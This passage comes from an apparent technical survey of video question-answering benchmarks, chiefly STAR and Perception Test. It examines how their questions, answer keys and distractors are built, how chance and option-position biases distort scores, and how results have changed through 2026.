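Video-MME's breadth also leaves some domains with few questions. The published percentages for the multilingual domain correspond to just 78 questions on 26 videos. Gemini's score of 78.2% in that domain has a margin of error of at least nine points either way, so it can't establish whether the model handles multilingual videos better or worse than other videos.

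## Questions generated by programs: STAR

Wu and colleagues wrote templates and rules for STAR, and software used them to turn existing video labels into about 60,000 questions with answers. The questions therefore don't depend on what a writer happens to notice, but any fault in the labels can end up in the answer key.

### From labelled videos to a graph

The videos come from Charades, whose annotators had recorded which actions people perform and when each action starts and ends. Wu and colleagues selected the videos for quality, steadiness and length, and cut them into clips around the labelled actions. Their description of each clip combines labels from four sources:

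1. Charades supplied the actions, such as taking a cup, with their times.
2. Action Genome, a later set of labels for the same videos, supplied the people and objects, and relations between them such as "holding".
3. A detector, which is a model trained to recognise relations in images, added relations between objects, such as a chair being to the left of a table.
4. A rule derived further relations from these. If a person is on a chair and the chair is to the left of a table, the software adds that the person is to the left of the table.

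The result is a situation hypergraph. An edge in an ordinary graph connects two things, such as a person and a cup, while a hyperedge can connect many. In STAR, each hyperedge is an action that groups the people, objects and relations in all the frames it spans. The hypergraph is a pair H = (X, E), where X is the set of people and objects and E is the set of actions, each with its part of the graph. Actions that overlap in time can share objects.

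STAR's vocabulary has 111 actions, 28 kinds of object and 24 relations. The templates can only combine these, so STAR has no questions about how many plates are on a shelf or why somebody wanted a cup.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a clip shows a person coming into a kitchen, putting a bag on the table and picking up a cup. A small hypergraph for this invented clip could contain three actions:

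| Action | Time | Relations in its frames |
|---|---|---|
| open the door | 0–2 s | person in front of door, person touching door |
| put down the bag | 3–5 s | person holding bag, person beside table |
| take the cup | 6–8 s | person holding cup, bag on table |

A template for sequence questions reads "What did the person do after…?", with placeholders for a verb and an object. The software fills these from the graph, then adds articles and adjusts the tense to produce "What did the person do after putting down the bag?"

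To find the answer, the software runs a functional program, a sequence of simple operations in which the output of one becomes the input of another. Researchers had already used such programs for questions about still images. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), for example, one operation lists the objects in a scene and another counts whatever list it receives. STAR has five types of operation. With simplified names, a program for the kitchen question would run like this:

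| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List all actions | open the door, put down the bag, take the cup |
| 2 | Find the one with the verb "put down" and the object "bag" | put down the bag, 3–5 s |
| 3 | From the full list, keep actions that start after that one ends | take the cup, 6–8 s |
| 4 | Read off the verb and object | "take", "cup" |

The marked answer is then "Took the cup". "Opened the door" would make a good distractor because it also happened, but too early.

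For a prediction question, the program looks up the answer in the complete graph, which includes the part of the action that the model isn't shown and has to predict.

At first, only 87% of the questions and answers generated from templates were grammatically correct. Wu and colleagues raised this to 98% with three rounds of automatic checks and corrections. They also provide STAR-Humans, a separate set of harder questions written by people, to test models on less regular wording.

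### Balancing the answers

Wu and colleagues dropped verbs and nouns that occur in only one combination, since "doorknob" would give the answer away if it only ever appeared with "grasp". They also resampled the questions of each type to balance the answers, and adjusted the options so that each is correct about as often as chance would predict. With four options per question, an option that appears in 100 questions should be the correct answer in about 25 of them.

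Even after these changes, a text-only model averaged 31.5% across the four question types, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Balancing the answers also affects what a prediction score means, because it makes rare actions more common in the benchmark than in daily life. Someone who picks up a cup, for example, is much more likely to drink from it than to throw it. A model whose predictions match everyday behaviour may therefore lose points.

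### What people accepted

"Rationality" in the table is the percentage of generated items in which a majority of the three crowd workers found no fault. "Consistency" is the percentage for which the option they chose matched the generated answer.

| | Interaction | Sequence | Prediction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 89.9 | 87.2 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Consistency | 82.5 | 85.3 | 80.4 | 78.5 |

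Consistency is roughly human accuracy on the unfiltered questions. Interaction questions are about actions that the clip shows in full, yet people disagreed with more than one in six of the generated answers to them. Some people will have been careless, but a rate that high suggests many of the answers were wrong or unclear.

Wu and colleagues kept only the questions that passed both checks. If both percentages cover all the generated questions, they must have removed between 22.5% and 44% of the feasibility questions and between 17.5% and about 28% of the interaction questions, depending on how many failed both checks.

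This filter makes STAR's answers much more trustworthy than the programs' raw output, but some faults can remain because an item could survive even if one of the three workers disagreed with the answer. On prediction questions, people who have seen only the start of an action can match the recorded answer only by guessing what comes next, so the filter favours clips in which the person did what most people would expect.

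### How a wrong label becomes a wrong answer

Suppose an annotator had marked the bag in the kitchen clip as put down at seven seconds instead of five. Taking the cup would then start before the bag action ended, so step 3 would leave it out. The program would return a later action if there was one, and nothing otherwise.

Missing labels can do just as much harm. Suppose the person closed the door right after putting down the bag, but nobody labelled that action. The program would still return "Took the cup", although a careful viewer might answer "Closed the door". If "Closed the door" were also a distractor, perhaps because the software had borrowed it from another clip, the item would have two defensible answers, but only one would be marked correct.

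*Look, Remember and Reason* (2023), a paper on training video models to track low-level detail, describes STAR's graphs as sparse because they cover only selected frames. The graphs may therefore omit an object that someone holds briefly between two of those frames. Errors by the relation detector can also spread to derived relations. If the detector puts a chair on the wrong side of the table, the rule for deriving relations also puts the person sitting on the chair there.

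Feasibility questions also depend on the graph, because the program can return only an action that the graph contains, whatever else the person could physically do. One STAR item asks what else a person is able to do with some food. Someone standing next to it could take it, hold it or tidy it up, yet only one option is marked correct. Wu and colleagues add spatial and temporal details to the questions to narrow the possibilities, but feasibility questions still did worst in both human checks.

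### What the diagnostic model found

To find out what makes STAR difficult, Wu and colleagues built a model called Neuro-Symbolic Situated Reasoning, or NS-SR. One part detects objects and relations in the frames. Another assembles them into a hypergraph and predicts anything the clip leaves out. A language parser turns the question into a functional program, and an executor runs the program on the graph. Wu and colleagues could replace the output of any part with the correct one and see how accuracy changed:

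| Correct information supplied | Interaction | Sequence | Prediction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The hypergraph, but not the program | 99.97 | 99.98 | 99.98 | 99.97 |
| Objects, relations and program, but not the hypergraph | 42.6 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 43.9 |
| Objects and program only | 37.5 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 38.2 |
| Nothing | 30.9 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

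Parsing the question barely lowered the score, as one would expect with such regular templates. The biggest drop, about 56 points on average, came when the model had to build the hypergraph itself, even with every object and relation correct. This may be partly because similar relations fit several actions. For example, a frame of a person holding a cup could belong to taking it, drinking from it or putting it down.

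Wu and colleagues' results also don't establish their conclusion that relations are harder to detect than objects. Replacing the correct relations with detected ones lowered average accuracy by 5.8 points, and then replacing the correct objects lowered it by another 7.5. Separating the two effects would require a test with correct relations and detected objects, which they don't report.

The hard part for this model, then, is perceiving the scene and turning it into a structured graph, since reasoning from a correct graph is trivial.

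The perfect score is much weaker evidence about the quality of the benchmark, because these same programs generated the answer key from these same graphs. The executor would have scored 100% even if half the labels had been wrong. If a graph records a remote control as a phone, a model using that graph answers "phone" and gets the point, while a model that correctly identifies the remote control from the video may lose it. On prediction questions, the complete graph already contains the next action, so the executor can score 100% without predicting anything.

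NS-SR was also weak. Without any correct information, it averaged less than 31%, slightly below the text-only model. ClipBERT, which works directly from video frames and text, averaged 36.8%. The breakdown shows where NS-SR failed, but a model that never builds a hypergraph may have different weaknesses.

### Exact labels in CLEVRER, shared labels in AGQA

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses computer-generated videos of simple objects that move and collide. The simulator determines every position and collision, so the labels can match the video exactly. The benchmark has 20,000 videos, half of them for training, and its questions are descriptive, explanatory, predictive and counterfactual. The correct answer to a question about what would have happened without a certain object can come from rerunning the simulation without it, which is impossible with real video.

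The programs for CLEVRER resemble STAR's. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021) describes an operation that keeps only the events after a chosen event, much like step 3 in the kitchen example. Another finds the earlier events that led to a collision.

*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a survey, points out that CLEVRER's clear images make it possible to study reasoning separately from the ability to pick out objects. The models that Yi and colleagues tested on CLEVRER did well on descriptive questions and badly on the other three types. STAR's diagnosis put the difficulty in perception instead, which the benchmarks' different demands may explain. Some CLEVRER questions require working out how a collision would unfold, though the objects are easy to see. STAR's home videos are cluttered and sometimes blurred, and its programs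 mostly look things up. Neither result shows whether perception or reasoning holds back video models in general.

*AGQA* (2021) is closer to STAR, because its programs run on the same Charades actions and Action Genome labels. One of its questions is what a person held after putting a phone down, and the model has to answer "bottle" without a list of options. The programs generated 192 million questions about some 9,600 videos, and balancing reduced the number of questions to 3.9 million.

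Even so, some categories remained biased. *AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, 2022) introduced a stricter balancing procedure, and the new balanced set has 2.27 million questions. This kind of repair is fairly easy when programs generate the questions, since nobody has to rewrite them by hand, but someone first has to notice the bias. STAR may therefore still contain other patterns that a model can exploit, even though its answer counts are balanced.

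STAR and AGQA share their source labels, so one missed action can produce wrong answers in both, and a good score on one is not fully independent confirmation of a good score on the other. In *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, crowd workers checked answers to questions derived from AGQA and accepted 84.4% of them. This rate is close to STAR's consistency before filtering, although the two checks used different procedures.

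### Scores since 2021

ClipBERT's 36.8% was the best result in 2021. It is the average of the model's scores on the four question types, which gives each type equal weight even though the types differ greatly in size. *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025) counts 2,398 interaction, 3,586 sequence, 624 prediction and 490 feasibility questions in its analysis of STAR. With that mix, ClipBERT would get

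(2,398 × 39.81 + 3,586 × 43.59 + 624 × 32.34 + 490 × 31.42) / 7,098 ≈ 40.5%

of all questions right. The method of averaging alone changes the result by almost four points, so a comparison between published scores needs to check which one each paper used.

By 2023, the model in *Look, Remember and Reason* reached 70.5% on the validation questions after training on STAR, using a language model with only 350 million parameters. Its training used STAR's own graphs to teach it to locate objects. The result fits the diagnosis that perception was a bottleneck. But STAR's answers come from the same graphs, so the model may also have learned some of the annotators' labelling habits.

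Models that haven't trained on STAR generally score lower. In August 2025, VideoChat2 led HyperAI's list of published results, *Zero Shot Video Question Answer On Star*, with 59.0%, followed by VidCtx with 51.1%. Flamingo-9B and InternVideo both scored about 42%. The results site Wizwand listed 78.6% as the best accuracy on STAR in June 2026. The listing omits the model's name and mixes in unrelated datasets also called STAR, so the figure is only a rough guide to the current best. The large 2026 audit by Song and colleagues covers 115 benchmarks, but not STAR, AGQA or CLEVRER.

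Some 2026 research uses STAR without its answer options. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) made feasibility and prediction questions open-ended so that models couldn't answer by elimination. They kept 100 questions from a pool of 590, all with reasoning that agreed with the marked answer. They then inserted a false statement into the reasoning and had five models continue from there. The models reached the right answer in only 28% to 50% of cases when the false statement was about an object and came in the first step. The models rarely used the video to correct the mistake explicitly. A model can therefore give a sensible chain of reasoning for a STAR question without checking each step against the clip.

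In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B 300 of STAR's prediction questions without the answer options. The model could answer, guess or say that the video didn't determine the answer. It refused 79.3% of the questions and gave the recorded next action for 9.7%. After training that encouraged it to guess from visible clues, the best version refused only 6.0% and was right on 33.4%.

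Most of this improvement came from the trained model answering more often. When the original model gave an answer or a guess, it was right almost half the time, compared with about 36% for the trained model, though the original may have attempted only the easier questions. Some of the remaining errors are probably reasonable predictions, since the graph contains only what the person actually did.

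## Videos filmed to a script: Perception Test

STAR's programs can use only what annotators had already labelled in existing videos. For Perception Test, Pătrăucean and colleagues started from the abilities they wanted to test, wrote scripts for scenes that would require those abilities, and had people film the scenes. Some of these scenes, such as a person tying their shoelaces wrongly, would be hard to find online.

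### From script to question

The team modeled 37 scripts on screening tests of human perception and wrote two to five variations of each script. A script describes the scene, the actions and the camera position, but the objects and the order of the actions can vary. At least a dozen of the roughly 100 participants filmed each variation, mostly at home.

In the cups game, a person hides a small object under one of several cups and shuffles them, and the model has to work out where the object is. The cups are identical in 483 of the 598 videos, so the model has to follow the right one through the shuffle. In 113 videos, however, the cups are transparent, and one frame from the end may be enough to locate the object.

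In another script, a person makes tea. Some variations include a failed step, such as pouring from an empty kettle, to test whether a model notices the failure. The scripts also include actions unrelated to making tea, such as hitting the kettle with a spoon, and objects from other scripts, such as tomatoes.

The team wrote the questions for each script. Several crowd workers then separately answered each question about each video, and the majority's choice counted as the correct answer.

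### The frequency baseline

Pătrăucean and colleagues argue that they can avoid language shortcuts by using the same question and options across variations of a script. For example, a question asking where an object is hidden has the same wording whichever cup covers it. By contrast, NExT-QA's question about a hand moving up and down a guitar hints at the answer, strumming.

But a model can still guess the answer to a repeated question if some options are correct more often than others. The team's frequency baseline shows how large this imbalance is. For every video, it answers each question with the option that was most often correct for that question in the training set.

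Suppose a test has two questions, with 100 videos each. In the cups game, the object ends up on the left in 34 videos, in the middle in 33 and on the right in 33. The other question is whether the camera is moving or static, and it is static in 85 videos. Always choosing the most common answer gets

(34 + 85) / 200 = 59.5%

of the items right. The camera numbers are realistic, because people filmed only about 15% of Perception Test's videos with a moving camera.

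On the benchmark's validation questions, the baseline scored 55.1% when it used all the training answers and 51.0% when it used eight per question. With no training answers, it could only guess and scored 33.3%.

Pătrăucean and colleagues attribute the baseline's 55.1% mostly to questions with only two possible answers. Every question needed three options, so they added "I don't know" to these, and it is never or very rarely correct. This doesn't fully explain the score. Even if every question had a useless third option, the baseline would score only 50% if the other two were equally common. Some of the real answers must therefore also be more common than others, as in the camera example.

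The team divided the videos so that the training, validation and test sets have similar mixes of questions, camera movement and other features. This makes the sets comparable, but it also helps the baseline, because an answer that is common in training is likely to be common in the test.

A model that hasn't seen the training answers can't use these frequencies directly, although it may guess that "I don't know" is rarely right. Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 454 validation questions without the videos. It scored 37.8%, which is 6.2 points above chance, the smallest margin among their six benchmarks. In the audit by Song and colleagues, a model without the videos scored 47% on a sample where chance was 33%. Repeating the questions therefore seems to weaken language shortcuts without removing them.

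### People and the models of 2023

To find out how hard the questions are for people, Pătrăucean and colleagues recruited 30 untrained participants who had not annotated the videos. They used 126 of the questions, each with one randomly chosen video. Each participant answered 42 questions, which gave 10 answers per question, and 91.4% of the answers were correct. Participants typically took half an hour, or about 43 seconds per question.

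Besides misjudging stacks that were hard to assess from the camera's position, people sometimes overlooked details very early in a video.

The models of 2023 were far behind. The table gives accuracy in percent on the validation questions.

| | No examples | Eight examples per question | All training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, 3 billion parameters | 43.6 | 45.8 | – |
| Flamingo, 80 billion parameters | 41.6 | 45.4 | – |
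| SeViLA | 46.2 | – | 62.0 |
| Frequency baseline | 33.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| People | 91.4 | – | – |

None of the zero-shot models beat the frequency baseline, which ignores the video and repeats the most common answer from eight examples of each question. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models were given no example answers. But Flamingo also did worse than the baseline when its prompt included eight examples of each question with their answers.

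SeViLA scored 62.0% after training, almost 29 points above chance but only seven above the frequency baseline. Most of its advantage over that baseline was in the semantics area.

Human and model scores on the Perception Test are averaged differently. The human average weights each question equally, while a model's accuracy weights each question-video pair equally, so questions with more videos count for more in the model's score. This difference could hardly explain the 45-point gap in 2023, but it matters once models come close to the human score.

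### Many videos, few questions

Controlling the questions so tightly limits their variety. Each of the 132 distinct questions recurs in an average of 288 videos, and the counterfactual category contains only five questions and the predictive category only seven.

Filming several videos to the same script helps in judging how well a model handles one particular question. Pătrăucean and colleagues point out that different people filming the same script choose their own objects and camera positions. If a model answers a question correctly across all those videos, its success probably doesn't depend on how any one of them looks.

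But a score for counterfactual reasoning is meant to apply to other counterfactual questions too. Suppose a model gets 95% on three of the five questions and 35% on the other two. If each question has the same number of videos, its category score is 71%. Filming another thousand videos for each question would make those five percentages more precise, but we would still know almost nothing about how the model would do on a sixth question.

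The usual margin of error does not account for this problem. If the 733 counterfactual items were independent, a score of 71% would have a margin of about 3.3 points either way. If the five questions are treated as a random sample of all counterfactual questions, the margin is about 41 points. Even that may be too small, because the team chose questions that suited their scripts.

The counterfactual questions also differ in the abilities they require. Working out what would happen if someone removed an object from a table takes knowledge of physics, but reversing a list of letters doesn't. An average score across these tasks doesn't show which of them a model can do. Pătrăucean and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven and say they plan to add more counterfactual tasks.

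Song and colleagues' audit found that 77% of Perception Test's questions were near-duplicates. They also used the similarity of both the questions and the videos to estimate how many truly different items a sample of 200 contains. The estimate for Perception Test was about 32, the same as the median for the benchmarks they audited. The variety of the footage may make up for some of the repetition in the questions.

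### The training set and the test server

The training set has 7,392 items, the validation set 19,140 and the test set 11,528. All of a participant's recordings of a script are in the same set, so a model can't train on a scene from one angle and be tested on it from another.

The training set is small for video models, but it has only 132 distinct questions, so there are 56 examples of each on average. Every question also appears in the test set, so a model trained on these examples is tested on new videos but not on new questions. For such a model, the frequency baseline's score of 55% is a better reference point than chance.

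In the first yearly challenge, each team could submit up to two sets of predictions a day, and 25 in total, to the server that holds the test answers (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, *Perception Test 2023*, 2023). This limits how far a team can tune its system to the hidden answers by trial and error. Teams also had to state whether they had fine-tuned their model on the training set.

### The yearly challenges

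The table shows each year's best multiple-choice result, in percent. The challenges also include tracking objects and locating actions or sounds, which are not question-answering tasks.

| Year | Best result | Type of system | Original questions | Questions added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.5 | Fine-tuned | 71.5 | – |
| 2024 | 76.5 | Fine-tuned | 76.5 | – |
| 2025 | 81.2 | Zero-shot | 83.7 | 65.4 |
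| 2026 | 91.4 | Fine-tuned and zero-shot models combined | 92.2 | 86.2 |

The 2023 winner was a version of SeViLA with larger components. Its gains were mainly in semantics, and it was not much better than the frequency baseline in memory and physics. The organisers planned to exclude fine-tuned models the following year, but the top two entries in 2024 were both fine-tuned versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. *Perception Test 2024* (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, 2024) reports that these entries scored 76.5% and 76.4%, and that a significant gap to human performance remained.

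In 2025 the organisers added 1,842 test questions, each with five options, but no training examples. *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) explains how these questions turn tasks such as tracking into multiple choice by adding marks to the video. In one type, a green circle briefly marks a point on an object, and the model has to choose which of five coloured circles marks the same point at the end. In another, coloured bars mark parts of a video in which someone puts covers on containers, and the model has to find the part where the cover was too small and fell into the container.

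The best overall score rose by 4.7 points between 2024 and 2025, but the new questions make this gain look smaller than it was. On the original questions alone, the best score rose by 7.2 points. The best zero-shot system also slightly outperformed the best fine-tuned one, which scored 81.0%, so a top score no longer required training on Perception Test's own questions.

However, the additions increased the number of distinct questions only slightly, from 132 in the original benchmark to 135 in the 2025 report and 141 in the 2026 report.

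By 2025, memory questions were no longer much of a challenge for models. Heyward and colleagues suggest this is because models keep all of a video's frames available while they answer. A person who misses an early detail can't go back to it. A high memory score therefore shows that a model can find information in frames it still has, not that it can remember information once the frames are gone.

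The 2026 winner combined a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B with two zero-shot models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Perception Test 2026* (Kitashov, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the individual models scored only 78% to 83%. For each question type, the winning team weighted the models by their accuracy on the validation set. This works especially well on a benchmark whose test set reuses the same questions, and it would help less with unfamiliar kinds of question.

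But the runner-up reached 91.0% with a single model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, used zero-shot with a prompt that made it collect evidence before comparing the options.

The winner was right more than 95% of the time on 66 of the 141 distinct questions, up from 36 for the 2025 winner. Its accuracy was 50% or lower on only two, both about physics. The remaining errors were mostly on tasks such as judging the temperature of poured water or predicting what would happen if an object had moved faster or met less friction. The results for individual questions are more useful than the overall score for identifying what a model still can't do.

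The best systems have now reached the human score of 91.4% on Perception Test. It is impossible to tell whether they are slightly ahead or behind, partly because the human study used only one video per question. If participants tended to make the same mistakes on the same videos, the human score's margin of error could be almost five points either way.

A model that matches people on Perception Test may still do worse than they do on other videos. Kitashov and colleagues write that models still perceive less well than the average person, especially in spatial tasks. In their challenge, Qwen3.8-Max scored 89.6% on the Perception Test questions, which are about scenes in kitchens and living rooms, but 60.4% on questions about routes and distances in videos of city walks. The city-walk questions have five options and are probably harder in other ways, so the difference doesn't measure the effect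 of unfamiliar footage alone.

### Adding criteria based on how people reason

*An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (Mitts, 2025) extends the benchmark by examining which skills people think they use to answer its questions. Mitts chose six Perception Test videos covering three kinds of task: following a shuffled object, counting actions and recalling a sequence of letters. In hour-long interviews, eight people answered the questions, explained their reasoning and then evaluated an AI model's answers. Mitts identified six skills from these interviews, and 1,515 survey respondents rated their importance.

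Memorising and prioritising (knowing which actions matter as they happen) stood out. About three quarters of respondents rated each skill very or extremely important, both for themselves and for the AI. Mitts divides these skills into smaller ones, such as filtering out distractions and recalling when something happened, and proposes questions to evaluate them.

Such questions could help explain a wrong answer in the cups game, where a model might lose track of the cup or miss where the object started. But the ratings show what people believe matters, which may differ from how they solve the task. Participants also often assumed that the AI's wrong answers were right, and sometimes doubted their own, so their opinions are a weak basis for judging how a model reasons. Mitts leaves it to future work to turn the proposals into validated questions.

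## How many answer options there are and how the wrong ones are made

SeViLA scored 46.2% on Perception Test and 63.6% on NExT-QA, both zero-shot. Pătrăucean and colleagues compare these scores directly, although chance accuracy is 33% on Perception Test and 20% on NExT-QA.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

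accuracy = p + (1 − p) / k

Solving for p gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

p = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Accuracy can be corrected for chance by rescaling it so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.40 with three answer options, 0.47 with four, 0.50 with five and 0.54 with eight, the number of options in Video-MME-v2.

After the correction, SeViLA scores about 0.19 on Perception Test and 0.55 on NExT-QA, and the gap between the two benchmarks grows from 17 points to about 35. For the fine-tuned versions, which scored 62.0% and 73.8%, the gap grows from 12 points to 24.

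The correction can also reverse an order. *Addressing Blind Guessing* reports SeViLA's accuracy on all four benchmarks, from separate runs:

| | Options | Accuracy (%) | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 5 | 63.8 | 0.55 |
| STAR | 4 | 46.3 | 0.28 |
| Perception Test | 3 | 45.3 | 0.18 |
| Video-MME | 4 | 39.9 | 0.20 |

SeViLA scored more than five points higher on Perception Test than on Video-MME, but slightly lower after the correction for guessing. Within one benchmark, where every question has the same number of options, the correction never changes the order of models. However, it widens the margin of error by half with three options and by a quarter with five.

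Pătrăucean and colleagues attribute SeViLA's lower score on Perception Test to the diversity of skills and the hard distractors. After the correction, the gap they have to explain is twice as large. Hard distractors probably account for part of it, but some of the benchmark's distractors are very easy, such as "I don't know" in yes/no questions. *Addressing Blind Guessing* points out that NExT-QA and STAR are both older than SeViLA, which did unusually well on them and may have been trained on them. If it was, the 63.6% on NExT-QA isn't really a zero-shot score. A fair test of the distractor explanation would keep the videos and questions the same and change only the distractors.

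### When a model can rule options out

The formula assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses at random from all the options. Often a model can rule out some of them. One NExT-QA question is about how a man reacted when some boys threw him a ball, and one option is "surround the boys", which a single man can't do. A model that rules this out and guesses from the other four has a 25% chance of being right instead of 20%.

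If two of the five options were this weak on every question, a model that could only rule out those two and guessed among the other three would get 33%. The formula would turn that into 0.17, the same score as a model that could answer a sixth of the questions and guessed on the rest. On Perception Test's yes/no questions, a model that never picks "I don't know" and guesses between yes and no gets 50%, which becomes 0.25. The frequency baseline's 55.1% becomes 0.33.

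Tempting distractors cause the opposite error by making the corrected score too low. If an attractive wrong answer pulls a model's accuracy below chance on some questions, its corrected score on those questions is negative and cancels some of the credit it earned on others. Chance-corrected accuracy therefore puts benchmarks on a common scale, but it estimates how many answers a model knows only if the distractors are about equally plausible.

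### Four ways to make a distractor

| | Where the wrong options come from | What can still give the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | Answers to similar questions about other videos | Some don't fit the details of the question |
| STAR | Something else that happened in the clip, something from another clip, and the most common answer to that type of question | The most common answer is rarely correct |
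| Perception Test | Annotators, and correct answers from other videos of the same script | "I don't know" is almost never correct |
| Video-MME | The annotators who wrote the question | Common sense rules some out |

To make the wrong answers for NExT-QA, Xiao and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar their meanings are. For each question, the software found the 50 most similar questions of the same type and took their answers as candidates. It dropped candidates whose similarity to the correct answer was above 0.9, because they might also be correct, or below 0.2, because they would be too easy to dismiss. It then sampled four of the rest, and people checked the options and changed some of them.

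These filters removed the most obvious clues. Always choosing the longest option gets 21.0%, and always choosing the shortest gets 21.4%. Choosing the option least like the other four gets 18.5%, slightly below chance, so the correct answer doesn't stand out from the others. Choosing the option most similar to the question does better, at 26.9%.

The remaining weakness is that a borrowed answer fits the question it came from, which may differ from the new question in an important detail. *Addressing Blind Guessing* gives the example of a question about how a boy made music from a piano. The options include "press piano keys", "press the handles" and "spread his arms out". All of these are things a person might do, but the word "piano" in the question is enough to pick out the right answer without watching the video.

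Wu and colleagues generated STAR's three distractors per question from its situation hypergraphs, each for a different purpose. The hardest is an action that happened in the clip but doesn't answer the question. Another is an action from a different clip, and the third is the most common answer. A model that can recognise actions but doesn't understand the question can often rule out the action from the different clip, and also the most common answer if it didn't happen in the clip. Guessing between the two remaining options gives an accuracy of about 50%, or 0.33 after the correction. No model that Wu and colleagues tested in 2021 reached that accuracy on any question type.

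The third distractor, the most common answer, is there to catch models that always choose it. This strategy scores 19.1% on interaction questions, 19.5% on sequence, 12.9% on prediction and 18.3% on feasibility, compared with 25% for random guessing. To see why, take the prediction questions. If the most common answer is always among the options, whether correct or not, a model that always picks it is right exactly as often as that answer is correct, which is 12.9% of the time. Suppose instead that it appeared only when it was correct. The model would then get those questions right and guess on the others, for a total of

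0.129 + 0.871 × 0.25 = 34.7%

The distractor thus turns a strategy that would beat chance into one that does much worse than chance. But it also makes the opposite strategy work. A model that never chooses the most common answer and guesses among the other three gets

0.871 / 3 = 29.0%

This is four points above chance, without any video. Wu and colleagues' two text-only models scored 28.6% and 30.0% on prediction questions after training on STAR, so learning which option to avoid could account for nearly all of their advantage over chance. It can't fully explain their results on interaction questions, where avoiding an option would score only 27.0% and the models scored over 32%.

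Perception Test has a neater way to make wrong options because several of its videos follow the same script. For some questions, Pătrăucean and colleagues first collected answers in the annotators' own words, then took the wrong options from the answers to other videos of the same script. For questions with many possible answers, they sampled wrong options according to how often each was correct for that script. Every wrong option made this way is true of a very similar video. NExT-QA and Video-MME can't use this method because each of their videos has its own questions. Even so, Pătrăucean and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating the wrong options is sometimes the simpler way to answer.

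The quality of Video-MME's hand-written distractors varies with the question. For a question about how many national flags appear in a video, the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and nothing in the text favours any of them. Another question is about the order of four steps in painting water lilies, and only two of the four options put creating the background first. A model that assumes painters start with the background has a 50% chance of being right without seeing the video.

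### Preferring an option for its position

Models may also favour an option because of its position in the list. *Addressing Blind Guessing* tested three models, Video-LLaMA, Video-LLaVA and SeViLA, for this bias on all four benchmarks. The tests made the questions impossible to answer, for example by replacing the video with black frames, deleting the question or making all the options identical. An unbiased model should then choose each position equally often.

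Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA were strongly biased toward the second option and tended not to choose the later ones. SeViLA's choices were much more even, especially on NExT-QA. However, SeViLA can't choose any option after the sixth, so a test with eight options would partly measure that limit. Video-LLaMA often commented on the video instead of naming an option, and it was given up to 30 attempts per question.

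If the correct answers are evenly spread, a preference for one position doesn't raise a model's score, because always picking the second of four options gets 25%, the same as random guessing. The preference lowers the score when it overrides a choice that would have been correct. If the correct answers are unevenly spread, the preference can also raise the score. For example, a model that always picks the second option gets 35% if 35% of the correct answers are in that position. Video-MME's published answers are uneven, so the researchers evened them out before testing.

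They also proposed a correction called BOLD. It measures a model's preferences among the options on three damaged versions of the questions: one without the video, one without the question text and one without the text of the options. It then divides the model's probabilities on the real questions by those preferences. Suppose that on the damaged versions a model gives the second option 40% and the other three 20% each. On a real question, it gives the four options 30%, 36%, 18% and 16%, so it would choose the second. Dividing gives 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so the corrected choice is the first.

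The biggest relative improvement was Video-LLaVA's on STAR, where accuracy rose from 34.7% to 37.2%, or to 37.5% with a tuned version of the method. The tuned version raised the chance-corrected score by almost a third, from 0.13 to 0.17. SeViLA's accuracy changed by less than half a point on every benchmark. All three models date from 2023, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current models. Song and colleagues' audit of 115 benchmarks includes more recent tests of option order.

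A simpler remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put the correct answer in each position once.

### Scoring answers without options

Without answer options, a model can't eliminate wrong ones or favor certain positions, but a person or a program then has to judge the model's own words. NExT-QA's word-similarity score can give a wrong answer most of the points, as it did for "mountain" when the correct answer was "beach". In another example, a model scored 55.56 out of 100 for answering "headphone" when a boy was pulling a rope.

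The measure also complicates comparisons between question types. On the test set, HGA scored about 10 points lower on causal questions than on descriptive ones when it was given answer options. Without options, the gap was 33 points, with scores of 18.0 on causal questions and 50.8 on descriptive ones. The wider gap fits Xiao and colleagues' warning that a model may only be telling the options apart. But reference answers average 3 words for causal questions and 1.4 for descriptive ones, and a model has more ways to lose points by wording a longer answer differently. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the models were poor at writing answers.

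A second reference answer allows for some differences in phrasing. Half of the open-ended test questions have one, and a response is scored against whichever reference it matches better. A baseline that always gives a popular answer scored 13.4 on the validation questions, which have no second reference, and 16.1 on the test questions. The extra references may explain much of that difference. Other word-based measures have similar problems. *MovieRecapsQA* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions about films, notes that measures such as ROUGE, which counts shared words, agree poorly with human judgments of whether an answer is factual.

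More recent work uses a language model to judge answers. In *VideoEval-Pro*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2025) took 5,562 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, including Video-MME, and removed the options. They kept only questions about videos longer than 10 minutes, with short answers that make sense without a list to choose from. This left 1,289 questions, 272 of them from Video-MME. They then tested 21 models on these questions with and without the options.

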